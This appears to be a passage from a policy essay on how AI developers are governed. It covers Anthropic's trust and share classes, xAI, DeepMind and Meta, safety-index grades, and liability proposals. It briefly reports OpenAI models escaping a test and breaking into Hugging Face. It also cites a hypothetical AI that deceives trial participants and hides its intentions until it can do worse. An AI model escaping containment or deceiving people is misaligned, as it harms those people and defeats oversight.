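Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The trustees are supposed to consider everyone the company affects, including, for example, a farmer in Bangladesh. But the company's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and the farmer cannot sue the trustees.

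The reasons Anthropic gave when it announced the trust resemble the objection to Hansmann and Kraakman's case for shareholder control, which is that the general public, unlike customers and workers, has no contract with the company. Anthropic argued that the more a company's decisions affect outsiders, the less the usual rules of corporate governance will serve them, and that AI may affect outsiders more than any earlier technology. Public benefit status allowed directors to consider the public, but Anthropic wanted most of them to be chosen by someone who would expect them to do so.

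### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, one person looks after property for another. A grandmother might leave $100,000 with a trustee for her grandson's education, and if the trustee spends it on something else, the grandson can sue. A purpose trust has a goal, such as maintaining a family tomb, instead of named beneficiaries. Since no beneficiary can sue, its founder usually has to say who may enforce it.

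Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. It owns a single share of special Class T stock, which gives it the right to elect and remove directors but no claim on profits. The trustees must use that right to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and its public benefit.

Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Both would have a motive to sue trustees whose caution hurt the business. The people at risk need protection mainly from trustees who are too compliant, but neither the company nor the shareholders have much reason to sue those trustees, unless the shareholders care about the mission for its own sake.

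OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general because it is a charity. Anthropic has not described its trust as a charity, and the trust's purpose includes balancing the returns of private investors. An attorney general who wanted to remove a negligent trustee would therefore have a much weaker claim to authority than Delaware's attorney general has over OpenAI.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the design, which led to the trust.

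The Trust's power over the board grew in stages that depended on time and money raised, with a majority of seats promised within four years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post based on copies of the charter obtained from Delaware, shows that one stage required Anthropic to raise $6 billion in total. The company said the delay would let it correct mistakes while it was small, and that outside checks would matter more as it grew.

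Anthropic's board chose the five original trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then trustees have served one-year terms and elected their own successors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the others were:

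- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and who joined in October

The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led a California working group on frontier AI models, but he was no longer a trustee by then.

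The four trustees are distinguished, but none made a career in AI safety research. The original group included Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, who now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge their performance. Bernanke's experience running an institution that must resist pressure from politicians and markets seems relevant. But trustees who can't assess a technical warning themselves will have to rely on someone who can, and much of that expertise is among Anthropic's own staff.

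### Five kinds of share

In September 2026, before its stock market listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would let its seven co-founders control most votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) compared the plan to founder control at Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic's prospectus, filed the next month, describes the result.

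| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and has no other ordinary vote | None |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, which has one share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the remaining directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
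| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |

Issuing more shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over how the group votes. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Keeping that promise would leave each with about $4 billion of stock and the same voting power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

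This separation of money and votes partly helps the people at risk. In the earlier worked example, a founder with $20 billion of stock expected to gain nearly $4 billion from a release that was very dangerous for everyone else. After giving away 80% of that stock, the founder would expect to gain about $750 million. That is still a fortune, but the founder would be less tempted, and impatient investors would find it no easier to outvote the founder.

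Class F disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL. This would slow anyone trying to take over Anthropic by buying its shares. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could one day be the most powerful body at Anthropic.

### One election and one shareholder proposal

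Suppose the trust wants to fill an empty board seat with an engineer experienced in investigating plane crashes. The trustees agree and vote their Class T share. Nobody else has a vote on that seat, so the engineer would join the board even if all the other shareholders objected. The trustees could also remove the engineer later.

The founders control the three seats that the trust does not fill. Their candidate wins by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder votes against. A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so while all seven remain, any four can decide the election. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, who then decide the outcome. Investors no longer elect a director of their own. Before the listing, those with voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate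 structure*, another LessWrong post.

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish the board's estimate of the chance that each new model will cause a catastrophe. Class A shareholders support the proposal by nine to one, which gives it about 45% of all votes. If the founders vote against it, it fails by 55% to 45%. The trust has no vote on it. If the founders support it, it passes even without the pension fund. American boards can usually ignore shareholder proposals of this kind, though, even when they pass.

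The trust has less influence over a decision to release a model. If the board allows a release that the trustees consider reckless, the trust cannot cancel it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the release, they would have to replace directors with people willing to overrule the chief executive, then wait for the new board to meet. If the company planned to release the model within days, they would probably be too late.

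The trustees might also not know about the release. The trust has a right to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. But letting customers use a model is different from transferring it to another company, so the trustees may get no warning of a release, which is the decision that matters most to the people at risk. A director who was worried enough could tell them.

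*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz published in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's announcement and loops's reading of the charter mention only a right to be notified. Both accounts could be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects, but that is slower and less certain than a veto.

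Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no "explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board over a dangerous release. At OpenAI, a named committee of the nonprofit can halt a release directly. Anthropic's trust chooses more than half the board, but it has less power than that committee over whether a release goes ahead.

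### Who can overrule or end the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. Because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong, Anthropic also added "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats.

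The figure most often quoted for this majority is 85%. It comes from an older version of the company's charter, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes. The charter offered two ways to reach the required majority:

- holders of at least 85% of the voting power could agree, leaving out the trust's share and the non-voting preferred shares
- a required portion of the founders' voting shares could agree, together with half of the preferred shares from the company's first funding round and 75% of the votes attached to its other preferred shares

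The second option suited a coalition of founders and investors. It did not require the support of employees with ordinary shares, so the 85% figure on its own made the trust look harder to overrule than it was.

By October 2026 the charter no longer contained either test. In it, loops found only a clause for converting the trust's share into an ordinary one, which required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other share classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

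The listing changed the balance again. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, reports that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". This helps to explain Class E, which has no financial value and gives employees votes on a few protected matters. The old 85% rule is therefore a poor guide to the trust's position today, and we can't work out from it how many employees the founders would need to persuade.

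Even if an 85% rule still applied to the general vote, outside investors could not reach 85% without the founders, because everyone else combined has only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes. Under either rule, outside investors cannot force the trust out alone, and the founders can do so only if enough other people agree.

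Employees might restrain the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to help founders who wanted to abolish the trust to release something reckless. But they also own shares, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, although they had no formal vote. If directors chosen by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, staff could make the same threat and also vote with the founders to overrule the trust. Someone who had resigned in protest, as Jacob Coxon did, would presumably have no Class E vote.

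The prospectus also addresses the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone with no duty to humanity. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions leave the directors a great deal of freedom, as they do at any public benefit corporation.

### What the trust has done

The trust's clearest achievement is its appointments to Anthropic's board. loops lists three of the trust's directors in October 2026: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Liddell and Narasimhan were the two members of the board's committee on safety and risk when the company filed its prospectus.

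None of the three is an AI safety specialist either. Narasimhan's background may still be useful, because he has spent years working under the rule that a drug company must show regulators a medicine is safe before selling it. Congress imposes no such requirement on AI developers, but a director used to one might ask for evidence of safety before a release.

The fourth seat belonged to Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur who resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. Narasimhan had joined in mid-April, so if loops has assigned the seats correctly, the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board for only about five weeks. The trust had still not replaced Kreps by 7 October, although it could have done so without anyone else's approval.

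The empty seat mattered because it left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. So if the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei would have decided. There is no sign that this happened, and directors do not usually vote according to who appointed them. A long search may also have produced a better candidate. But the trust's main power is to choose a majority of the board, and it did not use that power for those months, while the company prepared for one of the most important changes in its history.

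The trust reportedly played a part in Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model in 2026. It had no formal power to approve or block the release, so any influence would have come through advice or through the directors it had chosen. The episode would be strong evidence of the trust's power if the executives had wanted a wider release and given way, but not if they already favoured a limited one and the trustees merely agreed. The trust has not publicly removed a director, and its authority remains largely untested.

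The table applies the five governance rights to Anthropic after the listing.

| Right | The trust | The founders | Owner of one Class A share | Person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | Elects four of seven | Control elections for the other three | One vote, which the founders can outvote | None |
| Block decisions | Only by replacing directors | Can defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal, and can overrule the trust with employees | None in practice | None |
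| Get information | Advance notice of some actions | Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company | Public reports and some records on request | Whatever the company publishes |
| Sue | Probably not over the balancing duty | Own enough shares to enforce the balancing duty | For some breaches of directors' ordinary duties | Usually only for their own injury |
| Receive money | None | Any dividends on their Class A shares | Any dividends | Damages for an injury, if the company can pay |

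Anthropic created the trust to make directors take their balancing duty seriously, and the trust can dismiss directors who ignore that duty. But it probably can't sue them to enforce it, because the trust's one share carries no claim on profits and so seems to fall short of the ownership threshold for such lawsuits.

### Independence from investors

The best argument for the trust is that its members gain nothing from a risky release. In the earlier worked example, they would receive none of the shareholders' expected $282 billion but would face the same risk of death as everyone else. OpenAI's nonprofit is less independent of the company it oversees, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI stock and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

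The founders' votes add to this independence. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of the mission and warns Class A shareholders that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". An activist investor who wanted Anthropic to spend less on safety testing could buy every Class A share the founders don't hold and still be unable to elect a director without the founders' help. Investors who object to this arrangement can buy shares in another company.

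Founder control has not generally been bad for shareholders, either. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who studied American technology companies that listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one class of shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. Good founders may be better able to demand such terms, so the figures do not show that founder control caused the higher returns. High returns are also not evidence of safety, because a company can make its shareholders rich while endangering other people.

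Investors can put pressure on a company's directors without votes, as Microsoft did when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic depends on suppliers that are also investors, and any of them could make a long pause expensive. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the listing, according to Zinner, and still had a conditional agreement to provide another $10 billion of financing. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%.

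Anthropic has enough money to survive a delay of several months. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, for a total of nearly $250 billion. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the company probably couldn't pay for them if its board stopped sales of new models for years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the company's governance, and these commitments suggest that much of that pressure will come from suppliers as well as shareholders.

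### Secrecy and self-selection

Critics also object that outsiders know too little about the trust to judge it. In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement mentioned in the charter was public. The voting agreement, as loops pointed out, might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The trust did not have to make its own public filings. Prospective investors could demand answers or decline to buy shares, but the people at risk could not demand answers or opt out of the risk.

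Secrecy is much harder to defend for the rules on who can dismiss the trustees than for the trustees' discussions of a security flaw or a board candidate, where it can be reasonable. Publishing the rules would not help a hacker or a rival company, and it would let outsiders check whether the trust can do what Anthropic created it to do.

The way trustees are chosen is another weakness. The company's board chose the first group, and each group since has chosen its successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but could also cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

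Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to reappoint them. They could quickly replace a colleague who neglected the job, but they could also quietly drop one who kept raising objections. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, by contrast, serve 14-year terms so that politicians can't easily punish them for an unpopular decision. If the trustees as a group grew too close to Anthropic, they would still be choosing the people meant to correct that.

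The selection of trustees would be less circular if Anthropic let a court, a scientific academy or a group of governments nominate one or two of them. Each option would bring problems. Governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI quickly, and a scientific academy may know little about running a company. But the other trustees would find it harder to silence someone who owed the seat to an outside body.

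### Does the power to end the trust make it workable or weak?

Jesse Fried sees some value in a way to remove mission guardians, because investors who fear unaccountable guardians will pay less for shares or refuse to invest. On this view, Anthropic can raise enormous sums partly because investors know the trust's power is limited. A developer that could not raise money would leave the field to others, and even a fully independent trust would not protect anyone if the company went bankrupt.

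Others argue that a trust that can be overruled will avoid provoking those who can overrule it. Before the listing, critics argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. Defenders replied, fairly, that the trust still has some power. It can choose directors without asking permission, and overruling it would take time, require allies and attract attention that would embarrass a company that markets itself partly on its concern for safety.

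The balance between these arguments depends on who can use the power. The headline of Gioino's June 2026 article on Fried's work described a mission that Wall Street could veto. Since the listing, Wall Street has needed the founders' support to do so. The founders have billions of dollars at stake, which meets part of Fried's requirement that someone with money at risk should be able to restrain the guardians. But they include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

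If the founders want to delay a model that investors want to sell, the structure protects the delay very well. But if the founders want to sell and the trustees want to delay, the trustees must act through new directors while the founders try to win over the employees. The protection is therefore weakest when the founders underestimate a danger or fear that a rival will get ahead, which is when the people at risk would most need someone to stop the founders.

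A less one-sided rule could preserve much of what Fried values. Investors might keep the power to end the trust, but only after a year's delay or if a judge found that the trustees had neglected their purpose. The company could still get rid of incompetent trustees, but the founders could not remove good ones during a dispute over a release. Investors would probably pay somewhat less for the shares. That loss would fall on people who chose to invest, whereas most of the people harmed by a trust that gives way too easily would have had no choice.

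## Who speaks for the public at developers without a mission guardian?

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have no mission guardian like Anthropic's trust, which Anthropic's founders cannot remove without other people's help. If the controlling owner of one of these three developers wants a risky release, only a government has the power to forbid it on the public's behalf. xAI once had a legal commitment to the public but dropped it. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get Google to grant the company an independent structure. Meta created an independent board for social media posts but not for AI models.

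### How xAI dropped its public purpose

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated aim was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. The *Annual benefit report* section of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires the board of such a company to tell shareholders every year whether it thinks the company failed to pursue its purpose.

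xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The public found out the following year, when CNBC reported on records at the office of Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts.

Ending benefit corporation status is harder in Nevada than in Delaware, where board approval and a simple majority of the votes are now enough. A Nevada company has to amend its articles with the support of two-thirds of every class of shares, including shares that normally carry no votes (Nevada Revised Statutes' *Termination of status as benefit corporation* (2019)). Holders of just over a third of any one class could therefore have blocked xAI's change. Its investors had the right to vote on it and evidently let it through. Nobody else had a right to object, or to be told about it beyond the filing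 itself.

The farmer in Bangladesh probably lost little when xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, because Nevada, like Delaware, leaves enforcement mainly to shareholders. But the status could have mattered again in February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports terms of 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, any merger that ended its status would have needed the same two-thirds vote of every class of shares. Because Musk controlled both companies, that vote would have been one of the few chances for other investors to insist on keeping the public purpose.

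### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX is an ordinary Texas company that listed its shares in June 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's voting power after the listing at about 82%, mostly from Class B shares with ten votes each. The Class B holders elect just over half the board, and Musk's majority of all the votes lets him choose the other directors too. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which overseers of investment funds complained that Musk can be removed only if he votes for it himself.

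| Right | Elon Musk | Owner of one Class A share | Person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | Can elect the whole board | One vote, which Musk can outvote | None |
| Block decisions | Can defeat any shareholder proposal | None in practice | None |
| Get information | Runs the company | Public reports and some records on request | Whatever the company publishes |
| Sue | Owns enough shares to sue on the company's behalf | Must join with holders of 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf | Usually only for their own injury |
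| Receive money | Gains if the share price rises | The same, since SpaceX plans no dividends | Damages, if the company can pay |

At the offer price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion, well over half the value of all the shares it sold in the offering. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold for suing at another Texas company. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the balancing duty.

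Shareholders who met the threshold would still have to prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A reckless release might involve none of these.

Shareholders must also have held a 3% stake for six months to put forward a proposal, and must then solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk hold about 18% of the votes combined, so a pension fund that wanted a report on catastrophic risk would have to ask Musk for his vote.

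The remaining safeguard inside the company is Musk's judgement. He has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, and with 82% of the votes he could delay a model for years without fear of dismissal. But there is little sign that xAI is organised to advise him well on when to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions.

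Governments have had more success than shareholders. In January 2026, after xAI's Grok model produced sexualised images of real people, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. xAI restricted the feature within days. A country with no AI industry can influence a developer that wants its customers. But these governments acted after the harm had begun, and blocking a website would not protect anyone from an engineered pandemic.

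### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. As conditions of the sale, the founders reportedly required that Google not put their technology to military use and that an ethics board oversee it. *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a written agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk hosted the first meeting at SpaceX in 2015. The board seems to have lapsed soon afterwards.

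From about 2015 the founders sought a firmer arrangement. In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had asked for, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In Britain, such a company can have members who guarantee its debts up to a small sum instead of shareholders who own it. Google would have kept paying for the research, perhaps in return for rights to use it, but would not have had an owner's power to appoint the board. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left ethical oversight to a council made up mostly of its own senior executives.

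The founders had little bargaining power. They had already sold their shares, and in 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Google had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had bought and was still paying for. The founders could have resigned and taken researchers with them, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to do, but they would have needed another company's money and computers.

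Ben & Jerry's also negotiated before its sale, but its agreement was published, and its directors could sue Unilever over it. DeepMind's agreement was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had broken it. The promise about military use did not last. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the developers that once banned military applications and reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

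Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, warnings about dangerous capabilities go to internal bodies, including the Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. These councils may well influence decisions, and *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, credits Alphabet with "a real apparatus" for governing AI. But the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The council members also work for the company they are supposed to restrain.

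Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of Alphabet's votes. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remain directors, and they could overrule a chief executive who wanted a reckless release. SpaceX and Meta lack this check because the controlling shareholders of those companies also run them.

### Meta's outvoted shareholders

Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta but has about 61% of the votes. Such arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

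In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Meta report on the risk of generative AI spreading false information. The proposal won roughly a sixth of the votes. Shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg had only about 39% of the votes, so assuming he voted against it, more than 40% of the votes outside his control were in favour. Year after year, Zuckerberg has defeated proposals to give every share one vote, even though a large majority of the votes outside his control supported them.

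This shows that many of Meta's investors want more information than they get. It is weaker evidence that they would restrain a dangerous model, because Arjuna proposed only a report, on misinformation rather than catastrophe. The court in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* confirmed that Meta's directors have no duty to protect its shareholders' other investments.

Meta does have an independent body for another part of its business, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law. The board's advice on general policy is not binding. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the decision.

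Meta has not created a similar board for AI, probably because it would be giving up much more. Restoring a deleted post costs almost nothing, whereas delaying a leading model could cost billions of dollars. The Oversight Board also corrects mistakes after they happen. Meta has let anyone download many of its earlier models, and if it released a dangerous one this way, a later correction would be too late because Meta could not take back the copies. A useful board would need confidential test results before each release and the power to block it, so Zuckerberg would have to accept a veto over the company's main investment.

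Meta's own executives apply its safety framework and can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta's more detailed account of how AI could cause harm, but says the company undermines its whistleblower protections by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Those protections matter because the people at risk may depend on an employee to tell them about a danger.

### New laboratories and Chinese developers

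Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both saw OpenAI's mission guardians lose in 2023, and neither announced a similar body at the company they founded next. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence said in 2024 that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. That may remove the temptation to rush products out, but its investors still expect a return eventually. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation. The technology news site The Information reported in 2025 that Murati had enough board votes to outvote all the other directors combined.

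These choices fit Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will install guardians whom investors cannot remove. They point out that even OpenAI inherited its guardians from its origins as a nonprofit and did not really choose them.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have no mission guardian. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, and a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate most of Alibaba's directors. The Chinese government requires a security assessment and registration for many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. On paper this is a stronger check before release than anything in American federal law, although the assessments have focused heavily on political content. The government also answers to the Communist Party rather than to everyone at risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought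 leaving the danger of extinction entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" by the developers.

### Do developers with guardians behave more safely?

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities and "existential safety" (plans for controlling very capable systems). Scores run from 0 to 4.3, where 4.0 is an A.

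| Developer | Mission guardian | Overall | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | No | C (2.01) | C− | D |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | No | D− (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F |
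| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F |

The two developers with guardians came first and second. If guardians made no difference and the order were random, the chance of this would be one in 36. But some of the gap probably reflects the developers' home countries, and among the five with American owners, the chance would be one in ten. OpenAI was also closer to Google DeepMind, which has no guardian, than to Anthropic.

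The result is partly circular, because companies get a higher governance grade for having a structure that puts safety above profit. But leaving that grade out changes the top three scores by little more than a tenth of a point and keeps them in the same order.

A bigger problem is that the experts relied mainly on what companies disclosed. The five developers that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. A company that tests carefully but discloses little would score badly, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The evidence also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

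Even a perfect measure of safety could not show that guardians caused any difference between developers with and without them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, and that worry could explain both why they set up a trust and how they test their models. To separate the effect of a guardian from the effect of the founders' caution, we would also need cases where cautious founders chose no guardian and careless founders were forced to have one. Only two developers have guardians, which is too few to control for differences in founders, wealth, country and age.

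Changes within a single company are more informative, because its founder and country stay the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions although Zuckerberg's control didn't change, so a company can improve without a guardian. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The fall is hard to blame on the loss of its benefit status, which it had dropped long before. It was also the first time xAI didn't answer the survey.

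The guardians' record on promises to pause is worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to stop on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had built a lasting replacement. Guardians did not prevent this retreat, though they may have limited it.

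Some developers justified the change by saying that competitors might not stop. Fried and Reiter expect this problem wherever only one or two companies have guardians, because the others will rush to take any profitable opportunity those companies give up.

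## Could the people at risk be given rights they can enforce?

Developers were able to weaken their promises to pause because nobody outside the companies had a right to enforce them. Lawyers, legislators and campaigners have proposed rights that a company could not withdraw on its own. Some would let people sue developers. Others would let the public block a release, learn what a company knows or choose some of its directors. Many have precedents in older industries, including nuclear power and steel. Most of the proposals, though, would have an official act for the people at risk rather than let them act themselves.

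### Liability without proof of carelessness

Someone injured by an AI system in the United States usually has to show that the developer was careless or that the product was defective. Both are hard to prove when experts disagree about how a careful developer would behave. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American law already treats blasting with dynamite this way, because it can endanger other people even when done carefully.

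Under strict liability, a developer expects to pay for every injury, so it has a reason to use what it knows to look for precautions beyond those a regulator has thought to order. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

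The rule could also stop releases that would do more good than harm, because a developer would pay for all the damage but collect only a fraction of the benefits. In the large-benefit version of the earlier example, the release was worth almost $14 trillion to the world on average, but a company that expected to gain about $300 billion and pay $1 trillion for harm would not go ahead. It would still have a strong reason to pay for the extra testing, which cost $50 billion and saved outsiders at least $500 billion. Liability therefore seems better as a way to make companies careful than as a way to decide whether they should release a model.

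Foreign victims might not get a hearing in American courts. After the Bhopal gas leak, Indian victims sued Union Carbide, the American parent of the plant's owner, in the United States. A judge in New York sent the case to India in 1986, and three years later the company settled for $470 million. A farmer in Bangladesh who sued a Californian developer might have to start again in a Bangladeshi court, then find a way to collect any damages it awarded.

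The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back. From 9 December 2026, new EU product rules are due to let people injured by defective software sue its maker without proving carelessness. Those rules apply to products that a company has put on the market or into use. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about who should answer for harm during testing, before commercial release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such testing.

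American legislators are considering similar changes. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages.

### Damages for near misses

After human extinction, nobody would be left to claim damages. After a smaller catastrophe, the company responsible could probably pay only a fraction of what it owed. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil's main paper on the subject, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters like these. It proposes making developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they were running a much larger risk.

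In Noema, Weil imagines a drug company using an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system tricks people into taking part, and some are hurt. Ordinary damages would cover only their injuries. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system it could not control, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. Weil would add punitive damages, an award beyond the victims' losses, to charge the developer for that larger risk.

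Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of harm and a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss that reaches court. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If the court adds $1 billion to the near-miss victims' damages, the developer's expected extra payment is also $100 million. In general, if the catastrophe's expected harm is *C* and the probability of such a near miss is *q*, the extra award should be *C*/*q*.

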